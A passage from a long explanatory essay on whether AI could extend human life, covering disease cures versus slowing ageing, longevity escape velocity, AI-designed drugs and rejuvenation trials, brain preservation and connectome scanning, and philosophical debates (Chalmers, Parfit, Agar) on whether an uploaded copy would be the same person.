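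### Curing diseases and slowing ageing

Eliminating all cardiovascular disease would add only 2.87 years to the average life, according to *The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases*. Eliminating cancer would add about 2.2 years, according to *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging*. The gains are small because ageing raises the risk of almost every major disease at once. Someone who survives a heart attack at 80 is likely to develop cancer, diabetes or Alzheimer's soon afterwards.

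A simple model with invented numbers shows why slowing ageing would extend life more than curing a disease such as cancer. Suppose people aged 50 have a 0.4% risk of dying within a year, and this risk grows by 10% with each year of age. On average they will live to about 79. A cure that prevents a quarter of deaths at every age, roughly cancer's share in many rich countries, gives everyone the risk of someone three years younger. The risk still grows by 10% a year, so average lifespan rises by less than three years. If a drug instead halves the speed of ageing from 50 onwards, the risk takes two years to grow by 10%, and people live to about 95 on average.

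The same drug would add only about two years for people who start taking it at 80, because it slows further decline without repairing existing damage. A 40-year-old engineer who hopes for a very long life might therefore be satisfied with a drug that slows ageing, but the engineer's parents would need one that reverses it.

Treating diseases without slowing ageing can also leave people alive but unwell. Between 1990 and 2016, life expectancy in the United States rose by 4.5 years for men and 2.4 years for women. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* reports that about a quarter of the men's gain and a third of the women's was time spent in poor health. *Tragedy and delight* points out that slower ageing would make age-related illness less common at any given age.

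Ending every disease of old age might still not extend the human lifespan to the 150 years that Amodei foresees. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* calculates that eliminating them all would add 17.4 years to global life expectancy, raising it above 90. The calculation assumes that old people would still die of infections and other illnesses that mainly burden the young.

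### The distance to escape velocity

In 1990 the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky argued that human life expectancy was approaching a ceiling of about 85. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century* (2024), he and his colleagues compared that forecast with three decades of data from Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*.

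Part of the slowdown is arithmetical. Saving a newborn adds perhaps 80 years of life, while saving an 85-year-old adds only a few. Each further rise in life expectancy therefore requires a larger fall in death rates, as Olshansky explains in *From Life Span to Health Span*. He also warns against extending trends indefinitely. The record for running a mile fell steadily from 4 minutes 28 seconds in the mid-nineteenth century to 3 minutes 43 seconds, but nobody expects it to reach zero. The same warning applies to the trend behind Amodei's figure of 150 years.

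Regional data make a fixed limit look less likely. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, examined 450 regions of Western Europe. The average yearly gain in life expectancy had fallen to 55 days for men and 35 for women by 2018–19, but the regions where people lived longest still gained 77 days a year for men and 44 for women during the 2010s. The slowdown elsewhere was strongly associated with deaths between 55 and 74, which a biological limit on lifespan can hardly explain.

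*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* also projects that life expectancy will rise 37% to 52% more slowly across generations already alive than it did across those born from 1900 to 1938. The slowdown persists even if death rates improve twice as much as expected. But such forecasts extend existing trends, so they cannot account for a new kind of treatment.

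William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, similarly argues in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) that Olshansky's data cannot show whether a treatment to slow human ageing would work. The data cover decades in which nobody introduced one. Olshansky largely agrees. He calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on ageing itself.

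Escape velocity would require much faster gains than any of these regions has achieved, and most of the benefit comes just before medicine reaches it. Suppose that a woman of 60 can expect 25 more years. Each year she uses up one of them, and medical progress gives back a fraction *a* of a year. She will then live for another 25/(1 − *a*) years. If medicine adds 35 days a year, *a* is about 0.1 and she lives 28 more years. If *a* is 0.5 she lives 50 more, if it is 0.9 she lives 250 more, and if it reaches 1 her remaining time never runs out. (This ignores accidents and treats gains in life expectancy at birth as if they applied to someone of 60.)

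Life expectancy in Western Europe would have to rise seven to ten times faster to gain a full year every year. Amodei expects AI to accelerate biology roughly tenfold, which would be about enough if life expectancy rose in proportion to medical progress. Olshansky's data suggest that it does not, since life expectancy has risen more slowly while medicine has advanced quickly. AI would therefore have to produce a different kind of treatment as well as more treatments. De Grey told The Week that his plan for extending life in stages depends on therapies that repair damage rather than just slow its build-up.

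### What AI has contributed so far

The clearest clinical result from AI drug design concerns idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, mostly in older people, and often kills them within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein that drives the scarring, TNIK, and then to design a drug that blocks it, rentosertib. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to a candidate ready for formal safety studies. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years as the usual time for this stage.

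After trials in healthy volunteers, Insilico tested the drug on 71 patients in China. The results appeared in 2025. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers randomly assigned patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, while the patients continued their ordinary treatment. The trial was mainly meant to check safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this volume rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. A change of about 80 millilitres is large enough to matter to a patient.

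The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients will live longer. Rentosertib also treats only one disease of old age, so even complete success would add little to average life expectancy. The more important finding for longevity is that AI saved one and a half to three and a half years before human trials began, though it didn't make patients' lungs respond any faster.

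OpenAI's work with Retro Biosciences is closer to research on ageing itself. It builds on Shinya Yamanaka's discovery that four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. The proteins these genes produce work slowly and convert very few cells. OpenAI trained a specialised language model on biological data and used it to redesign two of the proteins. In August 2025 the companies reported that certain stem-cell marker genes were at least 50 times as active in cells given the redesigned proteins as in cells given the natural ones. The cells given the redesigned proteins also showed fewer signs of DNA damage.

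An AI system had improved a basic tool of rejuvenation research, the kind of contribution Amodei's forecast relies on. However, the experiments were done on cells in dishes, and both companies had an interest in presenting the results favourably. A cell that turns completely into a stem cell stops doing its old job, which would be disastrous in a living heart or brain. To rejuvenate a person, researchers would have to stop the process partway, and a more powerful protein could make that harder.

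### A rejuvenation trial in the eye

The first human trial of partial reprogramming began in 2026. The treatment, ER-100, uses three of Yamanaka's four genes to make old cells behave like young ones without losing their identity (Ledford 2026, *World-first*). A harmless virus carries the genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain. The genes switch on only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors can turn them off. In 2020, David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard and its collaborators had used the same genes to restore vision in mice with damaged optic nerves.

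That patient had glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Park (2026) reported in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* that by October, three people had received the treatment and two showed early signs of better vision. Life Biosciences reported in its own *Pipeline* that there were no serious side effects in the first 56 days. In the two patients who improved, at least 28% of the points in a standard visual test showed a clear gain. The company's safety board recommended tripling the dose for later participants.

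These are the most direct human results so far on whether doctors can make old cells young again, but they are very weak evidence that it is possible. The trial has no untreated group, and people often do better on visual tests with practice. Even a lasting improvement might only mean that damaged nerves had recovered. Pete Williams, an eye researcher in Melbourne, told Ledford that whether the cells are truly younger is a bigger question.

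Treating a whole body would be much harder than treating an eye. Researchers fear that reprogramming could turn some cells cancerous, and they chose the eye partly because side effects there are less likely to be fatal. Life Biosciences says it hopes to rejuvenate whole bodies eventually but is not attempting this now. Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma* states that researchers will follow participants for up to five years, since harm could appear long after a single injection.

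### The time that trials take

The most serious objection to the idea that AI could compress a century of medicine into a decade is that researchers would still have to wait to see what happens in human bodies. Suppose researchers recruit 20,000 people aged 60 and give half of them a drug that halves the speed of ageing. With the death rates in the earlier model, about 108 untreated people and 106 treated people would die in the first year. After five years the totals would be about 643 and 569, a difference just large enough that chance would rarely produce it. After ten years they would be about 1,600 and 1,250, and the effect would be unmistakable. Researchers could get an answer sooner by recruiting older people, but the drug would do less for them.

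Some researchers think metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for decades, slows ageing. *The economic value of targeting aging* uses estimates from a study of 41,204 men with diabetes, but notes that the drug's effect on ageing still awaits confirmation in a large trial. Faster drug discovery would not shorten that wait, because the drug already exists.

Sceptics also point out that AI learned to write and draw from billions of examples, and that developers could judge the results within seconds. There is no comparable collection of detailed measurements from human bodies over a lifetime. An AI system could generate thousands of promising treatments and still have little ability to predict which would cause cancer after eight years.

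People who expect faster progress reply that researchers don't have to count deaths. The rentosertib trial took only 12 weeks because doctors could measure lung capacity directly. Mair says researchers can now measure a person's biological age and test whether they are ageing faster or slower than expected. Researchers can check such measurements using blood samples that volunteers gave decades ago, since they already know which volunteers became ill and when. AI could search this data for better biomarkers, and might also build organ models accurate enough to rule out many bad drugs before anyone takes them.

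Biomarkers could shorten trials, but they could also mislead researchers, for example in trials of reprogramming. Many measures of biological age rely on chemical marks on DNA that change as people get older. Reprogramming alters those marks directly, so a treated person could look younger by these measures while their heart and kidneys kept failing. Researchers would have to follow at least some treated people for years to find out whether a biomarker works for a new kind of treatment.

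Reversing the effects of ageing would be easier to demonstrate than slowing them. If frail 80-year-olds could climb stairs again six months after an injection, researchers would know that the treatment had a remarkable effect without waiting to see how long the patients lived. Many people of that age might also accept a therapy with unknown long-term risks. AI could therefore greatly shorten the search for a treatment that visibly reverses ageing, but proving that it adds decades of life would still take decades.

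### Preserving and scanning a brain

Uploading faces different delays. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the three main requirements from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap: scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scan into a model, and having computers powerful enough to run it. Scanning with current methods destroys the brain, so it must first be preserved.

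The best-tested preservation method for this purpose is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published in 2015. Technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels to lock the brain's proteins in place. They then add antifreeze to prevent ice from forming, and store the brain at about −135°C. The Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes such research, awarded prizes for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018 after electron microscope images showed the connections between cells intact. McIntyre later co-founded Nectome, whose waiting list Altman joined.

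Traditional cryonics usually leaves out the fixative because its customers hope that doctors will revive them. Without it, the antifreeze draws water out of the brain and shrinks it, which makes the wiring harder to trace. A fixed brain keeps its structure better, but nobody knows how to bring it back to life, so the method suits people who would accept a copy. The prizes show that the brain's structure survives but leave open whether memories do. Someone who trusted preservation would also have less reason to hurry AI, since a fixed brain could be stored for a century while the remaining steps were developed.

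Researchers scan preserved tissue by cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. AI software then traces every nerve cell, or neuron, from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses through which they pass signals. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Another team mapped a male's brain and nerve cord in 2025.

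Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The sample contains around 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than the whole fly brain, and 523 million synapses, ten times as many as the fly's. People have checked only a small fraction of the tracing. The largest human sample at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

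AI has already made scanning far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish. The images would fill at least 2 billion terabytes, which the best recent compression could reduce to about 16 million.

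Studying dead tissue avoids the delays of drug trials. A preserved brain's structure does not change, so laboratories could in principle divide it among thousands of microscopes and work on all the pieces at once. Zanichelli and colleagues consider mapping a mammal's brain technically challenging but not fundamentally limited. Better AI would help considerably, since the newest tracing software already makes about a tenth as many of the most important errors as earlier programs.

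### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome built from electron microscope images shows where neurons meet, but it reveals little about which chemicals pass between them, which receptors receive those chemicals, or how easily each cell fires. It also misses most neuromodulators, substances that spread through brain tissue and change how whole groups of neurons behave. Neuroscientists disagree about how many of these details a faithful emulation would need.

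Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986. Forty years later, computer models can reproduce some of its behaviours, but no one has built a complete emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have recorded only about half of its neurons at once.

Such recordings show what the connections do. Before cutting up the mouse cortex, researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they can compare the neurons' wiring with their activity. Few data sets include both. In young zebrafish, microscopes can record about 80% of the brain, though usually too slowly to catch each signal. In mice the figure is around 1%, and in people it is far smaller.

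Physical constraints make it unlikely that anyone will record every neuron in a living human brain in the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how brain structure relates to activity in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure almost everything. Engineers could then use that relationship to fill in values missing from scans of larger brains. AI is well suited to finding such patterns, but researchers would still have to collect the data from living animals, and a relationship found in fish might not hold for human memories.

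A newer technique, expansion microscopy, could supply some of the missing chemistry directly. Researchers make tissue swell until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and attach labels that identify particular proteins. Laboratories have done this with small samples of mouse cortex. If researchers could do it for a whole brain, engineers would have to guess much less about its chemistry.

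### Running the model

Zanichelli and colleagues say a simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal processes. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one. A chatbot that imitates a dead person is therefore not a primitive upload, however convincing it becomes.

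The most impressive model of a complete adult brain is of the fruit fly's. Philip Shiu and colleagues built it in 2024 from the fly's wiring map and predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. They treated each neuron as a simple unit that adds up incoming signals and fires when their total passes a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones are needed for the fly to start feeding. It also predicted parts of the grooming circuit.

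This is good evidence that wiring can explain more than research on the worm suggests, at least for reflexes. But the model doesn't learn, and it omits the neuromodulators that help make a hungry fly behave differently from a full one. It also reproduces behaviour common to fruit flies, while an upload would have to preserve what distinguishes one individual from another. Nobody has shown that a model can recover a particular animal's memories from a scan.

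Computing power may be a smaller obstacle, depending on how much detail a model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would require about 10^18 calculations a second if simple firing neurons were enough, which today's largest supercomputers can manage. Modelling the electrical detail within each neuron would raise this to about 10^22, and modelling its chemistry to about 10^25. Zanichelli and colleagues find that a single modern chip is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain with simplified neurons but has too little memory. Researchers have also run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of chips. These networks did not copy any real person's wiring, so they tested the hardware but not whether uploading is possible.

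### Why AGI will probably come first

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats brain emulation as a route to AGI that does not depend on progress in machine learning. A running copy of a capable human mind could do human intellectual work. Robin Hanson's 1994 essay explored a world in which uploads arrived before other forms of AI. Some researchers still hope that AI with a brain-like structure would be easier to align with human values.

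This order of events now looks unlikely. AI developers can use any design that works, and they can test a new one within hours or weeks. People trying to upload someone must reproduce one particular brain, and they cannot finish until preservation, scanning, interpretation and simulation all work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a median date of about 2125 for emulating a human brain, far later than most current forecasts for AGI.

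Even rapid progress in neuroscience might not bring uploading before artificial general intelligence. Chips powerful enough to run a human emulation could also train larger AI systems, and AI developers could borrow a principle from a partly understood brain long before anyone had copied a whole one. Brain mapping also already relies on AI to trace neurons, so if progress in AI stopped, progress toward uploading would probably slow down too.

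Most people who hope to be uploaded therefore want AGI to achieve uploading, and cannot offer it as a safer substitute for building AGI. AGI could plausibly take over the tracing, design better microscopes and work out how structure relates to activity, but it would still need physical laboratories and experiments on living animals. It would also have trouble checking the emulation, because no one would have a complete recording of the person's brain activity for comparison. Engineers could test whether the emulation remembered the right things and behaved as the person had, but they would have few other ways to judge its accuracy.

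## Whether an uploaded copy would be the same person

An emulation of a woman's brain might remember her childhood, love her children and insist that she had survived. Uploading would save her from death only if the emulation were right. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) distinguishes whether the upload would be conscious from whether it would be the person whose brain was copied. It could be conscious and still be someone else, just as identical twins are both conscious but a twin who dies does not live on as the other.

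### Doubts about consciousness in an emulation

The best-known reason for doubt is John Searle's "Chinese Room", which Nicholas Agar (2011) describes in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*. Searle imagines sitting in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to write in reply to the ones people pass in. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. He concludes that computers also manipulate symbols without understanding anything. People who agree with him point out that a computer model of a volcano never erupts. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* discusses Searle's argument alongside Ned Block's "Chinese Nation", in which a whole population pass signals to one another as neurons do. Most people find it hard to believe that the nation would have experiences of its own.

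Chalmers leans towards functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another and not on what they are made of. He doesn't think our inability to explain how a computer could be conscious counts against computers in particular, because nobody knows how a brain could be conscious either.

Chalmers also argues more directly from a case in which engineers replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so his behaviour never changes. If he has no experiences at the end, they may have vanished at a single step, which would mean that one neuron made the difference between a full mental life and none. Otherwise they faded along the way, and at some stage he saw only black and white, for example, while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe and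 concludes that the man stays conscious throughout. Because the argument starts from a brain that is already conscious, it gives less support to the claim that an AI system that isn't a copy of anyone would be conscious.

Agar finds fading easier to imagine. People with Alzheimer's disease often notice their decline only when they fail at something they used to do. A patient whose implants did every lost task perfectly would never fail, so he might never notice his mind shrinking. Asking uploads about their experiences wouldn't settle the matter, because Searle also expects a good enough machine to say that it is conscious. The replacement argument also depends on the chips reproducing everything relevant about each neuron. Today's brain models leave out a great deal, including most neuromodulators, so early uploads might lack some experiences even if Chalmers is right.

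### Three accounts of survival

Even if an upload would be conscious, it might not be the same person as the original. Derek Parfit, whose work on personal identity shaped most later discussion of uploading, begins *The Unimportance of Identity* by distinguishing being exactly alike from being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, while a ball painted red looks different but is still the same ball. A perfect upload would be exactly like the original person, at least mentally, but survival seems to require that it be one and the same person.

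On the psychological view, people survive through continuity of memory, character, intentions and other mental features. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, notes that supporters disagree about which mental states matter, how many must carry over, and how later states must be connected to earlier ones. The last disagreement matters greatly for uploading because an upload's memories would come from the original person through a scanner instead of a continuously existing brain. Some versions of the view accept any reliable cause, and others require the same brain.

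Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism. An organism constantly replaces its matter and persists as long as its internal organisation does. It can outlast its mind, as when machines keep a body alive after all thought and feeling have gone. Opponents of animalism argue that if surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body and she woke with her memories intact, many people would say she had changed bodies, although most of the original organism had stayed behind.

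Moravec's idea that a person is a pattern resembles the psychological view, but a pattern can be in several places at once, as a novel exists in every printed copy. People rarely mind losing one copy of a novel if another remains, but the comparison is imperfect because a copy of a novel, unlike a person, has no point of view from which its own destruction could be bad. The New Atlantis reports that the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist, rejects Moravec's and Kurzweil's hopes and argues that uploading won't work.

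### A copy wakes and the original dies

In a hypothetical case, a retired teacher named Elena has her brain scanned on a Monday without any harm. That evening a conscious copy of her wakes in a computer, remembering the morning's drive to the laboratory. Elena goes home, plants a pear tree and makes up with her sister after a long quarrel. The following Monday she dies of a heart attack.

According to animalism, Elena is an organism and dies when that organism dies. The copy was never an organism, so it was never Elena, and scanning her did no more to help her survive than photographing her would have.

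The psychological view is harder to apply. Elena at home and the copy in the computer both continue the mental life of the woman who arrived at the laboratory, but they cannot both be her. If they were, they would be one person, yet one can be in pain while the other feels fine. Some philosophers hold that a person survives as whoever continues her most closely, which here is the woman with Elena's brain. If so, Elena dies on the second Monday. Her copy spent the week living a different life and knows nothing about the pear tree or the reconciliation.

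On Moravec's view, most of Elena survives. The pattern she had when she entered the laboratory is still running, and her heart attack destroyed only a week's additions to it. But this would be little comfort to Elena if doctors warned her on Sunday that she was about to die, because she would be afraid of what was going to happen to her, and the copy could not go through it in her place.

Parfit described a similar case in the book extracts published as *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*. A machine on Earth scans his body and builds a flesh-and-blood replica on Mars, but damages his heart, leaving him only days to live. The replica promises to look after his family and finish his book. In the story this consoles him only a little. Parfit argued that this reaction is a mistake and called such a prospect "about as good as ordinary survival" (Parfit, 1987).

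### Destructive scanning and gradual replacement

Scanning Elena's brain with today's methods would destroy it. An animalist would say this kills her, while on Moravec's view she loses nothing. The psychological view gives a clearer answer here than when the original survives, because the upload is the only remaining candidate for being Elena. She survives as the upload if any reliable cause of psychological continuity is enough, but dies if her own brain must cause it.

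Elena's survival might then depend on events that have nothing to do with her. Suppose the upload runs for a year before a technician in another city starts a second copy from the same file. If Elena survives only as long as nobody else continues her equally well, she stops existing then, although nothing has changed in the computer where she was living. Parfit discusses a version of this problem with replicas on Mars and on one of Jupiter's moons. The philosopher Bernard Williams had objected that whether a future person is me should depend only on how the two of us are related, not on what happens to a third party.

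Gradual replacement avoids this difficulty because there is never a second Elena. If surgeons swap her neurons for chips over several years, her memories, her character and the pattern all continue at every stage. She therefore survives on Moravec's view and on most versions of the psychological view. An animalist could agree as long as the chips keep her body alive, since an organism can have artificial parts, but not if engineers then move the processing to a computer and let the body die.

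*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* studies attitudes to uploading with a story based on a "Moravec transfer", like the operation in *Mind Children*. Tiny robots replace a researcher's neurons one by one, his body collapses, and he wakes inside the computer. The experimenters chose this version so that participants would not think of two copies of the same mind. The study therefore left out the most troubling case, in which the original person survives alongside the copy. Participants might have approved of uploading less if the story had included it.

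### Parfit's argument that identity may not matter

Parfit thought that people worry about the wrong thing when they ask whether a future person will be them. He supposed that all his brain cells had a fatal defect and that surgeons could replace them with healthy duplicates. The surgeons could replace a hundredth of his brain in each of a hundred operations, or they could remove all the old parts in a single operation before inserting the new ones. If survival requires the same brain, he survives the hundred operations but dies in the single one. This is because a brain, like a ship, can remain the same while its parts are gradually replaced. Yet both procedures leave the same new cells in the same arrangement, and differ only in the order of removal and insertion. Parfit could not see how that order could determine whether he lived or died.

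Parfit's general argument has two premises. The first is that a person's continued existence consists entirely in other facts, about a body, a brain and a connected series of experiences. The second is that when one fact consists entirely in others, only those others can be important in themselves. Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters. He thinks psychological continuity is most of what matters, and *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) says he counts it as sufficient whatever its cause.

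Parfit also imagined being divided in two. People have survived with half a brain, so he would presumably survive if surgeons destroyed half of his brain and transplanted the other half into a new body. Suppose they instead successfully transplant each half into a different body. The two people who wake cannot both be him. But his relation to each of them is the same as it would have been if the other half had been destroyed, and a second successful transplant can hardly turn survival into death. He therefore keeps everything that matters in survival, even though, strictly, he no longer exists.

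Mark Johnston objected to Parfit's premise that only the underlying facts can matter. He suggested that they may matter because together they make up a person's survival, even if none matters alone. He also argued that if physicalism is true, every fact consists in facts about particles, which don't matter in themselves, so Parfit's reasoning would show that nothing matters. Parfit replied that his argument covered only cases where someone who knew the underlying facts, and understood the word "person", would have nothing further to discover. Facts about particles don't meet this condition, because nobody could work out from the motion of particles alone that a man was in pain.

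This reply limits how far the argument supports uploading. Parfit thought that whether a future person would be him could be an empty question, but he never thought the same about whether a creature was conscious. The replicas in his thought experiments were also made of living cells. Someone who accepts his whole account of identity still has to decide whether a computer can have experiences. If it can't, uploading preserves nothing that Parfit valued.

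### What Chalmers leaves open

Chalmers presents two arguments about destructive uploading that reach opposite conclusions. One begins with a scan that creates a digital copy of a man called Dave without harming him. The biological Dave is clearly still Dave, so the copy is not. If the copy is not Dave while his body lives, it is hard to see why killing the body would make the copy Dave.

The other argument begins with gradual replacement, in which engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. Replacing 1% does not seem enough to make him a different person, and if he is the same person after each month, he is the same person at the end. If 1% seems too much, the steps can be smaller, down to a single neuron, and people lose neurons all the time without dying. Chalmers then speeds up the process from years to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives at every one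 of these speeds, he would seem to survive when engineers replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading.

The two arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers thinks an optimist should answer the first by treating a harmless scan as a kind of division, like Parfit's, in which Dave survives as both the original and the copy. He thinks a pessimist should answer the second by saying that the intermediate stages matter, because Dave survives from each partly replaced brain to the next, and an instant copy has no such chain. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends gradual uploading on similar grounds. It appeals to immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states bring about its own later ones. Printing a scan's results into a new machine doesn't qualify, because one thing is causing changes in another.

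Staying conscious throughout the process would also count in favour of gradual replacement. But a break in consciousness cannot be fatal by itself. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient and stop the blood flow to operate on an aneurysm. *killed by bad philosophy* tells of a man who dies after refusing this operation, while other patients have it and return to normal lives. *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (Wiley, 2019) likewise rejects the argument that scanning and copying fails because it interrupts the stream of consciousness. However, the surgical patients wake with the brain they had before, so their survival is not evidence that a copy would be the same person.

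Chalmers leans towards the psychological view of identity but does not settle on a theory. He is "most inclined to be optimistic" about destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before undergoing it. He is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34% favoured a psychological view of identity and 17% a biological one. Asked about a teleporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, 38% leaned towards saying the traveller survives and 31% towards saying the traveller dies. In the 2020 round, which included a question about uploading itself, just over half answered that it would be death and about a quarter that it would be survival.

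### Agar's wager

Someone offered uploading would have to decide without knowing whether it works, so Agar treats the choice as a bet, modelled on Pascal's argument for believing in God. If uploading works, the person gains a faster and more powerful mind. If Searle is right that computers cannot think, the person dies and is replaced by a machine with no thoughts. Someone who declines lives either way, and can still have enhancements that leave the brain intact. Agar argues that even a person who is 80% confident that computers can think should refuse.

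Suppose staying biological is worth *B*, successful uploading is worth *U*, and death is worth nothing. If the chance of surviving the upload is *p*, uploading is the better bet only when *U* is greater than *B*/*p*. At an 80% chance, life as an upload has to be worth more than 1.25 times as much as biological life. Doubts about identity raise this threshold. A woman who is 80% sure that an upload would be conscious, but only 50% sure that a conscious upload would be her, has a 40% chance of surviving by her own estimate, so life as an upload would have to be worth more than 2.5 times as much to her as biological life.

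Kurzweil expects uploads to become millions of times more intelligent than people. Agar replies that the benefit to the person would not grow in proportion. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though the average winnings are equal, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, a long, healthy biological life would satisfy most of the desires people now have. A vastly enhanced mind might even stop caring about the things that made the original person want to live, such as her children.

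*Searle's Wager* (Levy, 2011) disputes a stronger claim from Agar's book *Humanity's End*, that the bet needs only some chance that Searle is right. Levy objects that almost everything people do carries some chance of death. According to an account published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, his examples include crossing the road and getting the brain implants that Agar recommends. Levy also objects that Agar judges the risks from the position of future people with long lives to lose, but the benefits from the position of people today. Someone who had already lived for centuries with an enhanced brain might find another century of the same dull and value what only uploading could add.

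Agar conceded that the size of the risk matters. According to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), he argued that it is large enough to justify refusing to upload, because intelligent people who know all the arguments still agree with Searle. He asked philosophers to imagine a bet that pays a little money if their favourite theories are true and kills them if any are false. He was fairly sure of physicalism but would not bet his life on it. The article objects that this example only restates the wager in more general terms. The example also makes refusing look easier than it is, because its prize is trivial, while an uploader might gain a great deal. Agar's conclusion is convincing for someone who can expect centuries of good health without uploading and wants little more than that. For anyone else, the wager could favour either uploading or refusing.

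### When death is already close

Agar accepts that a terminally ill person might reasonably upload. Someone with one month to live would gain a year on average from a 1% chance of another hundred years. He thinks few people will be in this position, because he expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity before anyone can upload a brain. But this would not help anyone who fell terminally ill before then, and the evidence on life expectancy gives people now in middle age little reason to count on medicine getting there in time.

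A dying person might also have alternatives to uploading. Taveira (2025), in *From Carbon to Silicon*, imagines a crash victim who must choose between an upload and a dangerous brain transplant into a new body. A failed transplant would kill her, but a successful one would let her keep her own brain, which satisfies many people who would not accept a copy. She must weigh the risk of dying in surgery against the risk that the upload would not be her, and better surgery could reduce only the first risk.

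For now, people can choose only whether and how to be preserved. Nobody knows how to reverse Nectome's method, so its customers are hoping to survive as copies. Traditional cryonics leaves open the hope of reviving the same brain, which Chalmers compares to waking from a long coma. People who leave no brain behind have a fainter hope, since Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence might reconstruct them from videos, writings and other people's memories. He says his own strategy is to write about uploading, in case future minds rebuild him in response.

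### Uploading as a reason to build AGI

Animalists believe that a person is a living organism, so the prospect of uploading gives them no reason to build AGI for their own survival. AGI could save them only by keeping that organism alive, so medical research is the more sensible hope. They might still want a copy to look after their family or finish their work, but they would regard it as a different person who succeeds them.

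Someone who holds the psychological view and thinks an upload would be conscious has a better reason to want AGI, but the strength of that reason depends on the uploading method. Laboratories are working on destructive scanning, which Chalmers would hesitate to undergo. He trusts gradual replacement, but that would require devices that learn the behaviour of every neuron in a living brain, which is far beyond what researchers can do. Someone who shares his caution would therefore need AGI to do much more than speed up the tracing of brain slices.

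Moravec's view that a person is a pattern supports uploading most strongly, but it gives little reason to hurry, because a well-preserved brain would keep the pattern intact. Anyone who holds this view and wants AGI soon has to argue that preservation will fail, that the stored brains will not be safe, or that most people will die without being preserved.

On Parfit's view, being copied is about as good as ordinary survival, partly because ordinary survival matters less than people usually think. He wrote that his death was just the fact that no later experiences would be connected in certain ways to his present ones, and that when described this way, his death "seems to disappear". A person who came to see death this way could accept being uploaded without fear, but would also have less reason to take risks to make it possible.

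## Whether an artificial successor would be as valuable as a human

Most artificial successors would not be copies of particular people. If engineers filled the world with newly designed minds and humanity died out, no human would live on in them, even if Moravec and Parfit are right about uploading. People who would welcome this outcome must believe the new minds would be worth having in humanity's place. Page assumes this in his reported remarks, but a few philosophers have argued for it step by step.

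### The argument for replacement

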